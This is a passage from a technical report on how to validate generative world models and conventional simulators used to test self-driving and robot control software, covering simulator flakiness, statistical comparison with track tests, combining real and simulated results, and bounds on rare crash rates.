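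The driving software can also make results vary. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift-control system whose results vary even in a deterministic simulator, because the control software uses a randomised search. Testers can check for this by feeding the same recorded frames to the driving software several times. They can then replay one fixed list of actions repeatedly in the world model, so that any remaining variation comes from the simulator.

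### What does a fixed seed establish?

The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, so rerunning a world model with the same seed, network, inputs and order of calculation should reproduce the rollout. Engineers need this to investigate a failure, and an assessor needs it to confirm that a reported result came from the simulator.

A single rollout may be inaccurate, and it may also be unusual for that model. Oefinger and colleagues rightly fixed the seeds when they compared Vista and Epona, but they generated only one rollout per clip, so we can't tell from their limits of 1.6 and 3.2 seconds how much the result for a given clip would change with another seed.

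A fixed seed is also less useful than it seems for comparing two versions of the driving software. Both versions start with the same random numbers, but once one brakes earlier than the other, those numbers act on different scenes. A cyclist who rides straight in one rollout may then swerve in the other.

### Conventional simulators vary too

Engineers have usually treated repeatability as one of the main advantages of simulation. Several driving simulators turn out not to have it.

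Chance and colleagues ran six scenarios at a T-junction in CARLA, repeating each 1,000 times with fixed actions. They recorded everyone's position every tenth of a second and calculated the standard deviation between runs. They wanted it to stay below 1 cm, which they considered small enough to tell a collision from a near miss. These are the largest values they found:

| Scenario | All results | Computer at most 75% busy, before any collision |
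|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, with a collision | 59 cm | Almost zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The variation came mostly from collisions and from overloading the computer. Testers who only want to know whether the car hits someone can avoid most of this variation by stopping the simulation at impact and leaving some processing power free, but estimating how badly the person is hurt requires simulating the collision.

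An earlier check by the same researchers is more worrying. The paths were practically identical in 997 of 1,000 runs, but in the other three they were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who repeats the test 100 times has a 74% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

Small differences in position can change a verdict. A test is "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati ran randomly generated tests ten times each in five combinations of simulator and driving software (*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2023). In a simple lane-keeping setup, about 1% of the tests were flaky. In the worst setup, which used the simulator BeamNG, 74% gave inconsistent verdicts on whether the car kept a safe distance from other vehicles.

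Not all of these tests can be dismissed as glitches. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 tests with varying results and found only one that was physically impossible, in which the streets disappeared. In 11, vehicles became unstable, for example spinning on the spot. The other 28 showed ordinary differences, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others. The researchers conclude that testers should investigate such cases, since they may reveal real faults in the driving software.

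Repeating the tests also changed the number of failures. With a driving system called Pylot, Amini and colleagues found 19 tests that violated the safe distance when they ran each test once, and 66 when they took the worst of ten runs. A test that fails 10% of the time has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, so the second figure isn't simply a better count of dangerous situations. It applies a stricter standard, and a regulation would have to specify which standard it meant and how many runs to use.

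Developers who need a repeatable conventional simulator can apparently choose or build one. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that 31.3% of their benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none were in MetaDrive, another open-source simulator.

Another possible remedy is to run each test in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes the idea that a verdict is more reliable and less likely to be flaky if both simulators give it. Comparing their verdicts is an easy way to find results that need a second look. Agreement would be weaker evidence if both simulators were world models trained on similar recordings, because both would probably lack the same emergencies.

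### A world model with the randomness removed

One response is to build a world model that always gives the same output for the same input. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the camera with a small network that has no random input. The network converts a physical state, such as the distance to a stopped car and the vehicle's speed, into a single greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels. Ordinary equations determine how the vehicle moves next. This model is much narrower than GAIA-2 because it draws the scene but does not predict what anyone in it will do.

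With no randomness to allow for, a program can examine a whole range of starting states at once. In the braking example, it works roughly like this:

1. Start with a range of states, such as every distance from 6 to 8 metres and every speed from 6 to 6.4 metres per second.
2. Calculate limits on the brightness of each pixel across all those states.
3. Calculate limits on the braking commands that the driving software could give in response to any such image.
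4. Calculate limits on the distance and speed a tenth of a second later, and repeat for 20 steps.

If even the worst case within these limits never reaches the stopped car, the program has proved that no starting state in the range leads to a collision, which no number of sampled runs could prove. But the calculated limits are wider than the true ones, so the result is often inconclusive and the program has to split the range into smaller pieces. When Geng and colleagues also varied the strength of the brakes, about 56% of the starting states were still unresolved after 800 seconds of computing.

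There is a good argument against random inputs for this purpose. A safety analysis of an image generator with a random input has to cover every value that input might take, and the values don't correspond to anything physical. Across four control tasks, the bounds on how safely the system behaved were 1.9 to 69 times wider with such a generator than with one that had no random input.

The proof covers only the simulated loop, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, so someone still has to show that the images match those of a real camera. An independent assessor faces a further difficulty because the network is trained partly to produce images that make one particular controller brake as it would for the original image. This improves accuracy in the details that affect that controller, but a new version of the driving software might respond to different ones. When the researchers gave this part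 of the training much more weight, the images got worse while the braking commands stayed accurate. The FAA's rule against tuning a simulator to its test points addresses a similar risk.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) object that a model with one image per state leaves out the changes in conditions that make camera-based driving hard to verify. Their model has a few adjustable inputs, each with a stated range, that represent physical quantities such as lighting. A proof then covers every combination of values in those ranges.

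They tested this on a car braking for a stationary obstacle, dividing the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Their program proved 4,677 cells safe, found a failure in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all because the researchers had not yet analysed them. The analysis took 550 hours on a powerful graphics processor, for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and a world model with 29,000 parameters. GAIA-2 has about 290,000 times as many parameters, so this kind of proof is far from covering a generated street with moving traffic.

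For now, a developer who wants realistic traffic has to accept a simulator that varies, and the assessor has to judge it statistically.

### Replacing the single tolerance

In an invented example, a car on a test track brakes for a foam dummy crossing the road, and engineers measure the gap left when the car stops. They then start a world model from the opening frames of the test recording and generate the same test 200 times. The assessor has set a tolerance of 0.3 metres on that gap.

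| | Runs | Mean gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test track | 10 | 2.4 m | 0.2 m |
| World model | 200 | 2.5 m | 0.9 m |

Suppose first that the assessor follows aviation practice and checks one run, which has to leave a gap within 0.3 metres of the track average. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a generated run passes about 26% of the time. Even the real car would fail about 13% of the time. A developer who could try ten seeds and submit the best run would have a 95% chance of passing.

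Comparing averages avoids this problem. An ordinary significance test would be the wrong tool, because it looks for evidence of a difference and a developer could "pass" by collecting too little data to find one. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that the difference is smaller than the tolerance. The uncertainty in the difference between the two means is

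√(0.2²/10 + 0.9²/200) ≈ 0.09 metres.

This gives a 90% confidence interval, the usual choice for an equivalence test at the 5% level, of about −0.05 to 0.25 metres for the difference. The whole interval lies within ±0.3 metres, so the world model passes.

The simulator should not pass, because about 5% of its generated runs leave a gap of less than 1 metre and about 0.3% would end in a collision. Almost no real runs leave so small a gap, since 1 metre is seven standard deviations below the track average. Generating more runs would not expose the fault, because it would only make the estimate of the average more certain.

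The excess variation can also hide a real danger. Suppose that with another version of the software the car needs half a metre more to stop than it has, so it hits the dummy in practically every track run. If the world model again adds 0.1 metres to the average and has a standard deviation of 0.9 metres, the car stops in time in about a third of the generated runs, and a tester who generated only one could wrongly pass the software.

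The assessor therefore needs to compare the whole distributions. One way is to use the Fréchet distance, the same formula that underlies FVD, but to apply it to the gap instead of to image features. For two normal distributions it is

√((2.5 − 2.4)² + (0.9 − 0.2)²) ≈ 0.71 metres,

which is more than twice the tolerance. The result is in metres, so an engineer can judge whether it matters.

The choice of method matters when there are only ten track runs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common way to compare distributions, uses the largest difference between the shares of real and generated runs below any given gap size. Here that difference is 35 percentage points, at a gap of about 2.75 metres, with 96% of real runs and 61% of generated runs below it. With so few track runs, the difference would have to be about 42 points to be significant, so the test could easily miss the fault. Comparing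 the variances is far more sensitive here. The generated variance is about 20 times the real one, and a ratio above about 3.4 would already be hard to attribute to chance.

Averages and standard deviations can still hide a few extreme results, such as the three stray CARLA runs. The other 997 runs were almost identical, and the distribution was far from normal. A separate limit on each tail would help. The assessor could require that no more than 1% of generated runs leave a gap of less than 1 metre, unless track tests show that real runs do so more often, and set a similar limit on implausibly large gaps. The world model in the example would be expected to produce about ten runs in 200 below 1 metre, well over the 1% limit.

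The track data are the weak point because there are only ten real runs. Even if none of them left less than 1 metre, the true share of such runs could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, unless one assumes a particular shape for the distribution. That assumption is reasonable for a car braking repeatedly on dry tarmac, but much less so if the software occasionally recognises the dummy late, because the results would then form two clusters.

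These limits work only if the developer cannot choose the runs. The assessor should fix the number of runs and the limits beforehand and pick the seeds, and the developer should report every run, including those in which the video broke down. The yearly check would also need more runs than in aviation. If the standard deviation is 0.9 metres, the developer would need about 142 runs before the change and another 142 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-metre change in the average. If the standard deviation is 0.2 metres, about 7 runs each time would be enough.

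### When should the results vary?

The dummy on the track moves along a rail, so nobody's choices affect the real results. The car and its software account for nearly all of the 0.2-metre standard deviation, and any extra variation in the simulator is a fault for this test.

The kind of fault is less obvious. A world model trained on city streets might make the dummy move like a person, who could hurry or stop. That variation would be wrong for the dummy but might be right for a pedestrian. Engineers could check by measuring how the dummy and the car move in the generated videos. If the dummy's speed varies but the car's braking does not, the model may still be usable for tests with people. If the same braking command produces a different deceleration each time, the model is unsuitable for tests with dummies or people.

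When simulating public roads, too little variation can be more dangerous than too much. If 30% of real drivers refused to yield, a simulator that generated only the most likely response would still produce traffic that always gives way, making aggressive software look safer than it is. Yan and colleagues similarly criticise older simulators because their rule-based traffic lacks the randomness of human drivers. In aviation, the FAA expects stall models to include apparent randomness where the real aircraft shows it.

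A simulator can also produce the right amount of variation from the wrong source. At one crossing, for example, real gaps might have a standard deviation of 0.9 metres, almost entirely because pedestrians step out at different moments. A world model whose pedestrians all behave identically but whose brakes are erratic could match that figure exactly. It would pass a comparison of distributions at the crossing, then give misleading results wherever the pedestrians behaved differently. Testing first with the dummy, whose movement is fixed, would reveal the erratic braking.

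Developers can make this easier by turning some of the randomness into a setting. Yan and colleagues show that their model can start from the same frame, follow the same path and generate drivers who either yield or rush, depending on a text prompt. A tester can then run both cases and weight them by how often real drivers do each, instead of relying on random sampling to produce the right mixture. The tester would still have to check that the prompt changes only the drivers' behaviour and doesn't also affect the car's brakes.

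## How far can agreement with real tests support claims about rare crashes?

A simulator's agreement with real tests can support claims about how often driving software fails on average, if failures are common enough to appear in those tests. It gives little support for claims about rare crashes, because a few hundred real tests will probably include no such crash and so can't show whether the simulator would have reproduced one.

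Action-following scores and comparisons of repeated runs show whether the generated world moves and varies as it should, but an authority also needs to know whether the simulator's verdicts are right. A simulator with excellent scores may still go wrong in the few cases that decide a test, and visible flaws don't necessarily lead to wrong verdicts.

### Pairing each simulated test with a real one

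In paired testing, engineers run the same version of the driving software in the same situation in reality and in the simulator, then compare the results. Suppose they stage 100 different situations on a track with foam dummies, and the car hits the dummy in 10 of them. Two simulators each produce 10 collisions, so both match the collision rate on the track.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
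| Collision on the track and in the simulator | 8 | 1 |
| Collision on the track only (false pass) | 2 | 9 |
| Collision in the simulator only (false fail) | 2 | 9 |
| No collision in either | 88 | 81 |
| Correlation between the verdicts | 0.78 | 0 |

Simulator B gives the same verdict as the track in 82 of the 100 situations, but a program that placed 10 collisions at random would match as many on average. A high share of matching verdicts is easy to achieve when most tests end safely.

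*Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) gives a driving example of the same problem. A car might brake hard equally often in simulation and on the road, but in simulation because it wrongly detects pedestrians in crowded scenes, and on the highway because it reacts to scraps of tyre. Comparing distributions is still the right method for many runs of one test, but when the tests cover different situations, simulated and real results have to match in each one.

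### Why a correct ranking is weaker evidence

Suppose three driving systems have real failure rates of 1%, 2% and 4% in tests, and a simulator estimates 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%. Every estimate is ten times too low, yet the simulator ranks the systems correctly. The Pearson correlation, the usual measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, is also perfect because it ignores any constant factor or offset.

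That is good enough for a developer choosing between two versions of its software, but not for an authority, which has to decide whether the best version is safe enough when all three might be too dangerous.

Robotics researchers often also report a ranking score called the mean maximum rank violation. For each system, they find the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs. They then average these values over all the systems. A score of zero means that the simulator ranks the systems correctly, as it does for the three driving systems above.

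### What robotics researchers have found

Most published evidence on the test results of learned simulators comes from experiments with robot arms. Failing to pick up a carrot does little harm and happens often, so researchers can collect hundreds of results from real tests.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, trained a world model in which control software moves a generated robot arm. They then used GPT-4o, an AI model that can interpret images, to judge from video frames whether the robot completed its task. They first compared success rates in the world model with those in LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator that stood in for reality. They tested one control program, OpenVLA, on four groups of tasks, then added random noise to its movements to make it perform worse.

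| Control program | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| OpenVLA with a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA with more noise | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA with the most noise | 0% | 12% |

The world model underestimated how often the normal program, whose movements were in its training data, would succeed, and overestimated this for the noisy programs, whose movements were not. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the model generates false successes when the actions are unfamiliar. The estimates are rough, with standard errors of up to 16 percentage points for the noisy programs, but the gap between 9% and 50% is hard to attribute to chance.

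GPT-4o's mistakes are too few to explain the pessimism. It recognised about 95% of the successes in LIBERO videos, so the ones it missed would lower a rate of 91% to about 86%, not to 69%.

This pattern is worrying for driving because software that drives badly is the most likely to do something no human driver did. A simulator with the same fault would score competent software too low and dangerous software too high. It might still rank them correctly, as this simulator did with the three noisy programs.

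A later version of the work, *WorldGym* by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, compares the world model with real robots. Papernotes' summary of this version gives results for three control programs on 17 tasks, with 10 real trials per task.

| Control program | Real success rate | Success rate in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

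The average gap is only 3.3 percentage points, much smaller than in the comparison with LIBERO. The ranking also matches, although the real trials are barely enough to rank the lower two programs, because the 1.5-point difference between them has a standard error of about 4 points with 170 trials each.

The correlation across individual tasks was 0.78. It rises to 0.99 when calculated from the three averages in the table, because errors on different tasks cancel out. Some of the disagreement on individual tasks comes from the real trials, since a success rate based on 10 attempts can easily be off by 15 points. Even so, a correlation between averages is weak evidence that any particular verdict is right.

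*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats the WorldGym test with five world models and takes the real success rates from an earlier publication. Reusing results saves a lot of work, but it meant nobody could go back and find out why a real attempt failed when its simulated counterpart succeeded.

The largest of these comparisons with real robots to describe its trials in detail is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The team adapted the company's Veo 2 video model to follow the movements of a two-armed robot, then checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of the control software and five tasks. For ordinary conditions, they used 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated attempt lasted 8 seconds, and people judged whether it had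 succeeded.

The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. The researchers then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and recreated the edited scenes with real props. For their best version, the simulator correctly predicted that success would be lowest with the unfamiliar object and highest with the toys. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but it covers only four kinds of change, and four unrelated pairs of numbers would correlate at least that well about 7% of the time.

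Three other projects compared world models with RoboArena, a programme that tests control software on real robots:

- Runway's *Accelerating robot policy evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.95 across eight programs, using 1,450 simulated attempts and about ten human graders for each.
- *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports 0.989 across eight programs and 4,188 attempts.
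- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six programs, each tested in the same 90 sessions.

All three figures are correlations between six or eight averages. The last project also gave the world model the actions the robot had already taken in reality, so the control software never had to react to a generated image. That removes one of the main ways a closed-loop test can go wrong.

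Conventional simulators can also do well on this kind of comparison. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* used one and found a strong correlation between simulated and real results in more than 1,500 paired trials.

Oefinger and colleagues make a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes the main evidence for the top level of their ladder, and cite WorldGym as an example. That seems reasonable for robot arms. OpenVLA failed about 50 of its 170 real trials, which gave the researchers plenty of failures to compare. But driving software that is nearly ready for approval might go through 170 real tests without a crash.

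### What Waabi and Wayve have reported

Urtasun's company, Waabi, uses paired testing to measure the realism of its simulator, Waabi World. Engineers rebuild a real drive in the simulator, including the other vehicles, the weather and the light. The same release of the driving software then drives the rebuilt scene in a closed loop, usually for tens of seconds, and the engineers compare its path with the one it took on the road. The formula is

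realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

Waabi World scored 99.7%, which Urtasun calls "irrefutable evidence" that it reproduces real driving. The method is good because it tests the whole loop and compares the same situation each time. The result is harder to interpret because Urtasun doesn't give the number of drives, explain how Waabi chose them or say what the distance between simulated and real positions is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, a simulated truck that covers 500 metres in 20 seconds could average 1.5 metres from its real position and still score 99.7%.

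The published examples are lane changes, an exit ramp and traffic merging, with scores of 99.0% to 99.8%. None involves a crash or an emergency stop. Waabi World also models vehicles and sensors explicitly, so its scores are not evidence about fully generative world models, although Urtasun points out that the same method would work for them.

Wayve's GAIA-3 is fully generative. *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that in early studies simulated tests "closely" mirrored real driving results, and that the share of synthetic tests that had to be rejected fell to a fifth of its earlier level. The article doesn't give the number of tests, a correlation or any other measure of agreement. The rejection rate could have fallen from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. It would also help to know which tests Wayve rejects, since discarding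 the most difficult scenes would make the remaining results look better.

Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the British government to validate world models for safety evaluation. So the company doesn't seem to regard the question as settled.

### Combining real and simulated results

Testers can combine a few real tests with many simulated ones using a method called prediction-powered inference. They use tests run both on real vehicles and in simulation to estimate the simulator's error, then correct the results of a much larger set of simulated tests.

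Suppose a car fails 8 of 100 real tests and 5 of the same 100 tests in simulation. It then fails 6% of 10,000 further simulated tests. The simulated failure rate was 3 percentage points too low on the first 100 tests, so testers add 3 points to the 6% and estimate the real failure rate at 9%.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a closely related method called control variates, which gives the simulator a weight β according to how informative it is:

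estimate = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/N) Σ βG′ⱼ

Here F is the real result of a test, G is the simulated result of the same test, and G′ is the result of an extra simulated test. There are n paired tests and N extra ones. The example above has β = 1. For any β, the variance of the estimate is

Var(F − βG)/n + β² Var(G)/N.

A larger β removes more of the random variation that the real and simulated results share, but adds more of the simulator's own. With the best choice of β, the variance is that of the real tests alone multiplied by

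1 − r² × N/(n + N),

where r is the correlation between real and simulated results. As N grows, this factor approaches 1 − r².

| Correlation r | Variance, compared with real tests alone | Width of the confidence interval | Real tests needed to match 100 without simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% | 75 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 60% | 36 |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the number of real tests needed by only a quarter, even with unlimited simulation. Simulator B from the earlier example has a correlation of zero, so it doesn't reduce the number at all.

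Luo and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, tried this on real driving. They paired 138 drives through junctions with reruns in a reconstruction-based simulator, and added 781 simulated drives. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision. In an experiment with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance hardly changed.

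The driving result is the strongest published evidence of agreement here, but the test was easy. The simulator rebuilt drives that the same software had already made, so the car had little reason to leave the recorded path. Even a correlation of 0.995 also leaves room for errors that matter. The researchers' figures imply that the real distances had a standard deviation of about 12 metres, of which about a tenth, or roughly 1.2 metres, is unexplained. The error may be smaller when vehicles are close together, but if it isn't, it could easily turn a collision into a near miss.

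*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller benefit for a robot arm and a conventional simulator. With 60 paired tests, up to 700 extra simulations and a correlation of 0.72, the confidence interval was 14% narrower than with real tests alone, and the method needed about 25% fewer real trials. The formula for control variates would give an interval about 28% narrower. Part of the difference arises because the method keeps its stated confidence level even with few tests. When the correlation was close to zero, simulation did not help.

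Badithela and colleagues warn that control variates lack this guarantee. The method estimates the variance from the paired tests, and the estimate may be too low when there are few of them. In their experiments, the interval could contain the true value less often as they added more simulations. An authority that accepts combined results should therefore ask how the developer calculated the interval, because a method that produces a narrower one may be understating the uncertainty.

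Both methods also assume that the paired tests and the extra tests come from the same mix of situations. Developers often break this assumption by choosing the most interesting cases for road tests. Both methods estimate an average, and Luo and colleagues say theirs may not capture rare, severe outcomes.

Someone has to measure the correlation between real and simulated crashes, which is difficult when crashes are rare. If software crashes in 1 of every 10,000 tests, 138 paired tests have a 1.4% chance of including even one crash. Without a crash, every real result is the same and the correlation is undefined. The tests then provide the estimator with no information about the simulator's ability to reproduce a crash.

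### What 10,000 runs without a crash establish

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent simulated tests and sees no crash. The formula for miles driven without a death works for tests without a crash too. At 95% confidence, the highest crash rate that is still plausible is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3 in 10,000.

For any large number of runs N, the bound on the simulator's crash rate is about 3/N. To bound the real crash rate q, the developer also needs to know s, the share of real crashes that the simulator reproduces. The simulated rate is at least s × q, so q can be as high as 3/(N × s).

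| Share of real crashes reproduced | Bound on the real rate after 10,000 runs | After 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 1 million |
| Half | 6 in 10,000 | 6 in 1 million |
| One in ten | 3 in 1,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| None | No bound | No bound |

More runs lower the bound in every row except the last, but they don't show which row applies. If the simulator never generates the kind of glare that blinds the car's cameras, running it a million times instead of 10,000 won't reveal that failure.

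The runs must also be independent. If a tester generates 100 runs from each of 100 starting scenes, and crashes depend mainly on the scene, the evidence is closer to 100 independent runs than to 10,000, and the bound is about 3%.

The best argument for simulation is that when the tested event is rare on the road, a crash rate per test translates into a much lower crash rate per mile. In an invented example, a pedestrian steps out in front of a car once every 100,000 miles. If the software passes 10,000 simulated versions of this event, and the simulator reproduces every real crash, then with 95% confidence the software hits such a pedestrian at most 0.3 times per 100 million miles. Getting the same bound on the road would take about a billion miles. But if the simulator reproduces only a tenth of the crashes, the bound rises to 3 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the rate of all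 road deaths in the United States.

Testers have to estimate s from real crashes. They can rebuild each crash in the simulator up to a few seconds before impact, connect the software that was driving at the time, and see whether the vehicle crashes again. If the simulator reproduces 20 out of 20, then s is at least 86% at 95% confidence, since 0.86 to the power 20 is about 5%. The bound after 10,000 clean runs would rise only slightly, to 3.5 in 10,000, but the guaranteed confidence of the combined claim would be 90% instead of 95%.

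Companies with large fleets probably have enough crashes for this. A company that has not yet put its cars on the road may have none, but could stage collisions with foam dummies for some types of crash. However, s depends on the software as well as the simulator. A simulator whose images are too clear may reproduce every crash caused by slow braking but miss those caused by poor recognition of pedestrians. A value of s estimated from the old software's crashes could therefore be misleading for a new version.

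### Do learned simulators produce too few crashes?

Urtasun puts the human rate of life-threatening accidents at roughly one per 10 million miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, a developer would have to record about 400,000 hours of ordinary driving to capture one. The recordings contain many more near misses, but those ended well because somebody braked or swerved. A model trained on these recordings could learn that dangerous moments usually pass, and then simulate a pedestrian hurrying out of the way when the software being tested fails to brake.

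This explanation fits the noisy robot programs and the driving models in which other road users vanish. But other results point the opposite way. The Veo simulator showed too many failures, and driving software in generative simulators completed only a small part of its routes.

Both faults can exist in the same simulator. Suppose it misses 9 out of 10 real crashes but, when its images break down, adds as many false crashes as it missed. The total crash rate would then look right, as it did for Simulator B. If a developer discarded the runs with broken images, the false crashes would disappear and the simulated rate would fall to a tenth of the real one.

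Training on more failures may help. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* describes a world model that was designed to represent failures as well as successes and predicted average success rates very accurately. But *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* reports that current designs struggle to represent the effects of actions, even with extra failures in the training data.

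Some crashes are certain whatever other road users do, so testers can check for them without a recording. If testers command a path straight through a parked lorry, the simulated car should hit it. If the lorry fades away or slides aside, the model has failed. A few hundred such commands with different objects, speeds and angles would give a useful estimate of how often the model fails this way. The check is easy to run but covers only simple collisions, so it can't show whether a cyclist who hears the car would have swerved into it.

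Testers also need a reliable way to detect the crash. In WorldGym's published code, the AI judge receives only three frames of each rollout. That is enough to tell whether a carrot ended up on a plate, but a car could easily clip a cyclist between frames.

### What generated corner cases can show

Developers can also generate dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes 300 interactive scenarios covering eight types of corner case (rare and difficult situations). The idea comes from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars.

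A tester describes an object in words. One AI model generates it in 3D, and another decides where to place it in an existing street scene. A world model then cleans up the images, for example where the object doesn't fit its background or the view has become blurred. The driving software drives through the edited scene in a closed loop, and its performance is scored with a detailed collision measure.

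This gives the world model a smaller role than in a fully generative simulator. Because the inserted object has a definite shape and position, the simulator can presumably calculate a collision from geometry instead of detecting one from the video. Testers would still have to check that the cleaned-up image shows the object where the simulator placed it.

The abstract mentions no comparison with real crashes, so the benchmark's most convincing use is to find faults. If software drives into a generated sofa on a motorway, engineers have a specific failure to investigate. They can also test several driving systems on the same 300 scenarios.

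The failure rate in these scenarios does not estimate the crash rate on real roads, because the designers chose the types of corner case, and those types occur in different proportions on the road. Passing all 300 scenarios would suggest a failure rate below about 1%, but only for scenarios from the same generator in the same mix, and not for corner cases outside the eight types tested.

The Veo study shows how to check a generated failure in the real world. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into their scenes and looked for unsafe behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it closed it on scissors lying on the keyboard. The researchers then set up both scenes with real props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

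Car developers could likewise try to reproduce the simulator's failures on a track with foam objects. If 19 of 20 also happened there, engineers would know that the simulator raises few false alarms. They still wouldn't know how many real failures it had missed, because every track test began with a failure the simulator had found.

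## How would a world model's limits be enforced, and what would end its approval?

An authority could approve a world model for stated conditions and require it to stop a test, without passing or failing the vehicle, whenever the test goes outside those conditions. This would require a detector for unfamiliar situations, and the detectors published so far are better at ranking a model's errors than at measuring them. The approval would also have to lapse when the developer changes the model, or when the model can't reproduce a failure that happened on a real road.

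### Why a list of conditions is not enough

Engineers choose the conditions that make up a vehicle's operational design domain, and anyone can check whether a particular street, speed or amount of rain is among them. A world model's limits depend on which scenes and actions its training data happen to contain, not on a list that someone chose, so Oefinger and colleagues call its boundary statistical.

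Suppose a developer has a million clips of city driving. A cyclist rides beside the car in 2% of them, the road is wet in 10%, and the driver brakes hard in 0.1%. If these conditions occur independently, only two clips show all three. Cyclists, wet roads and hard braking could each be on the permitted list even though the model had almost no examples from which to learn what happens when they coincide. Such gaps in the training data move whenever the developer retrains the model on new recordings, but the list stays the same.

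Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated control tasks and found that its errors concentrated where the training data were sparse. They describe how a model given an unfamiliar maze may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. A driving model with this fault could turn an unusual junction into an ordinary one, and the video would still look normal.

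### Looking for disagreement

One way to find the gaps is to train several networks on the same recordings, each from a different random start, and give them all the same scene and action. Their predictions should differ most where the data are thin, but they may also differ because other people are unpredictable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) therefore separates the two causes, since only thin data is a reason to distrust the model.

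*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) is the most thorough test of disagreement as a warning signal. It examined a network that predicts a four-legged robot's movements and has five separate outputs, whose spread serves as the signal. After 100 steps, or two seconds, the spread had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error, so it was very good at picking out the worst runs. But the spread was far too small, so the true outcome fell within one predicted standard deviation 4.6% of the time, when it should have done so 68% of the time. If a driving simulator had the same fault and predicted a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the real error would be larger about 95% of the time.

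The signal is also less useful for finding when a run goes wrong. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which covers the same robot simulator, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.61 when all runs were pooled but only 0.42 within a run.

Training five copies of a video model with billions of parameters would be expensive. It would cost less to generate several futures from one model with different seeds and see how much they vary. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that the futures generated by a driving model vary too little for this. The study gave eleven video models the start of 200 real drives, generated 16 futures for each, and measured quantities such as the distance to the car ahead.

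If a model's probabilities are right, the real outcome is equally likely to take any of the 17 places when ranked among the 16 generated ones, so it should fall outside their range in 2/17, or 11.8%, of cases. It did so in 28% of cases for the best model and 61% for the worst. In one drive the car ahead braked, but none of the 16 futures generated by the model Orbis 2 showed it braking. A tester who took the agreement between those futures as a sign of reliability would have missed the braking. The largest errors were in the test car's own motion, which would be set in a closed-loop test, so the figures for other traffic alone may be somewhat better.

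Hansen and Wang got a more encouraging result from a similar signal. In their simulated tasks, disagreement between seeds correlated with the error of the generated video, at about 0.80 in absolute value. Both findings can be true, because a model's outputs can vary more where they are less accurate and still vary far too little everywhere.

### Distance from the training data

A detector can also compare each new situation with the nearest examples in the training data. Engineers usually measure the distance between the network's internal summaries of the situations, since comparing pixels would exaggerate unimportant differences such as cloud cover. The comparison has to include the action as well as the scene.

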